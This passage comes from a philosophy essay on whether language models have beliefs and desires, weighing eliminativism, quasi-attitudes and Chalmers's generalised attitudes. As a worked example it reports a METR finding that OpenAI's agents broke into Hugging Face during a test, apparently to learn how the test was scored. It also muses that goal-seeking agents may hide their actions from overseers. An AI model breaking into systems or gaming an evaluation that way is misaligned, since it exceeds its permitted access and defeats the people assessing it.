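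These results show that both people and models can invent reasons, but not that either lacks beliefs. A shopper who is wrong about *why* she prefers a pair of stockings may still prefer them. Rosenberg goes further and says that our sense that our thoughts are about things is an illusion that helped our ancestors cooperate.

Even if he is wrong and introspection does prove to each of us that we have beliefs, it doesn't separate people from models, because I can't introspect your beliefs any more than I can a chatbot's. I infer your beliefs from your behavior and your similarity to me. The similarity is good evidence, and we have much less of it for models. But it is only evidence, so first-person access helps us detect beliefs. It would be part of belief only if nothing could believe anything without being able to tell that it did, and that would exclude dogs and babies.

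### What to say instead

An eliminativist might give up the argument and still want people to stop using words like "belief" and "want" for language models. This would have drawbacks in cases where motives matter. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, they seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how the test was scored rather than by stealing the answers.

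One alternative is to describe only what the agents did, in a log of commands and messages. Investigators need such a log anyway, and it avoids the risk Shanahan warns about, that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make it easy to see language models as more human than they are. But the log doesn't contain METR's distinction between seeking the answers and seeking the scoring method. If somebody had left the answers within easy reach, agents seeking the answers would have taken them and stopped, while agents seeking the scoring method would have kept looking. As with the chess program that had never turned a pawn into a knight, we can't tell from a list of past actions which to expect.

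Cappelen and Dever illustrate this loss well with a safecracker who fails to open a safe. We could instead claim only that he can go through the motions of safecracking, which is very unlikely to be wrong but is useless for planning a robbery.

Attributing only quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to the agents still lets us predict their behavior. We could say that they quasi-wanted to learn how the test was scored, and expect them to act accordingly. An interpretationist loses nothing by adding the prefix, because she thinks that wanting something consists only in being successfully interpreted as wanting it. A representationalist loses something, because she thinks a desire is an inner state that helps cause behavior, and a quasi-desire need not be one. Block's lookup table would have as many quasi-desires as a person. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism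 attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Using the prefix avoids this objection, since it doesn't commit us to saying that the states are mental, but it doesn't distinguish the lookup table from a system whose inner states guide its behavior.

Readers may also misread "quasi-desire" as "fake desire". Anyone who uses the term to say that models have *only* quasi-desires is making the eliminativist's claim and needs an argument for it.

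In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a category broader than ordinary propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. His generalised propositional attitudes also include maps, models and goals that need not belong to a mind. Even a thermostat might have them, since it registers that the room is at 60 degrees and aims for 70.

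Chalmers explains why researchers need to identify a system's attitudes as well as its concepts. If they find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, they still don't know whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it is representing an earthquake, it matters whether the system thinks one has happened or is trying to cause one. In the Hugging Face case, if we found the concept of a scoring method in the agents' activations, we still wouldn't know whether they were trying to understand the method, copy it or avoid it.

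Talk of generalised attitudes preserves these distinctions but loses detail. Because the category includes thermostats, placing an agent in it gives little information about how flexibly the agent pursues its goal, or whether the goal will survive a change of instructions. Researchers would have to add that information case by case. An eliminativist who adopts this vocabulary and agrees that the agents had the goal of understanding the scoring method, in the sense that their choices were directed at it, has also given up her claim about goals.

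Chalmers expects that researchers will eventually need new concepts, since "belief" and "desire" are crude even for people. For example, they might define a "session goal" as a state that directs an agent's choices within one context window, that a later instruction can replace, and that ends with the session unless the agent leaves itself a note. This term would be more informative than "goal" and would not suggest a lifelong ambition. But researchers would at first know very little about session goals, whereas everyone already knows a lot about wanting. For instance, people who want something look for ways round obstacles and may hide what they are doing from anyone who would stop them. Researchers who gave up the word "goal" too early would lose those expectations, some of which may apply to agents.

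Changing the terminology also doesn't settle an argument by itself. In Jessica's satirical dialogue in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a speaker tries to present a study of how language models make decisions. The audience objects to "beliefs", so she tries "subjective distributions", "belief-like representation", "pseudo-probability vectors" and finally "states". Somebody objects to each one, and her time runs out before she can explain what the models did.
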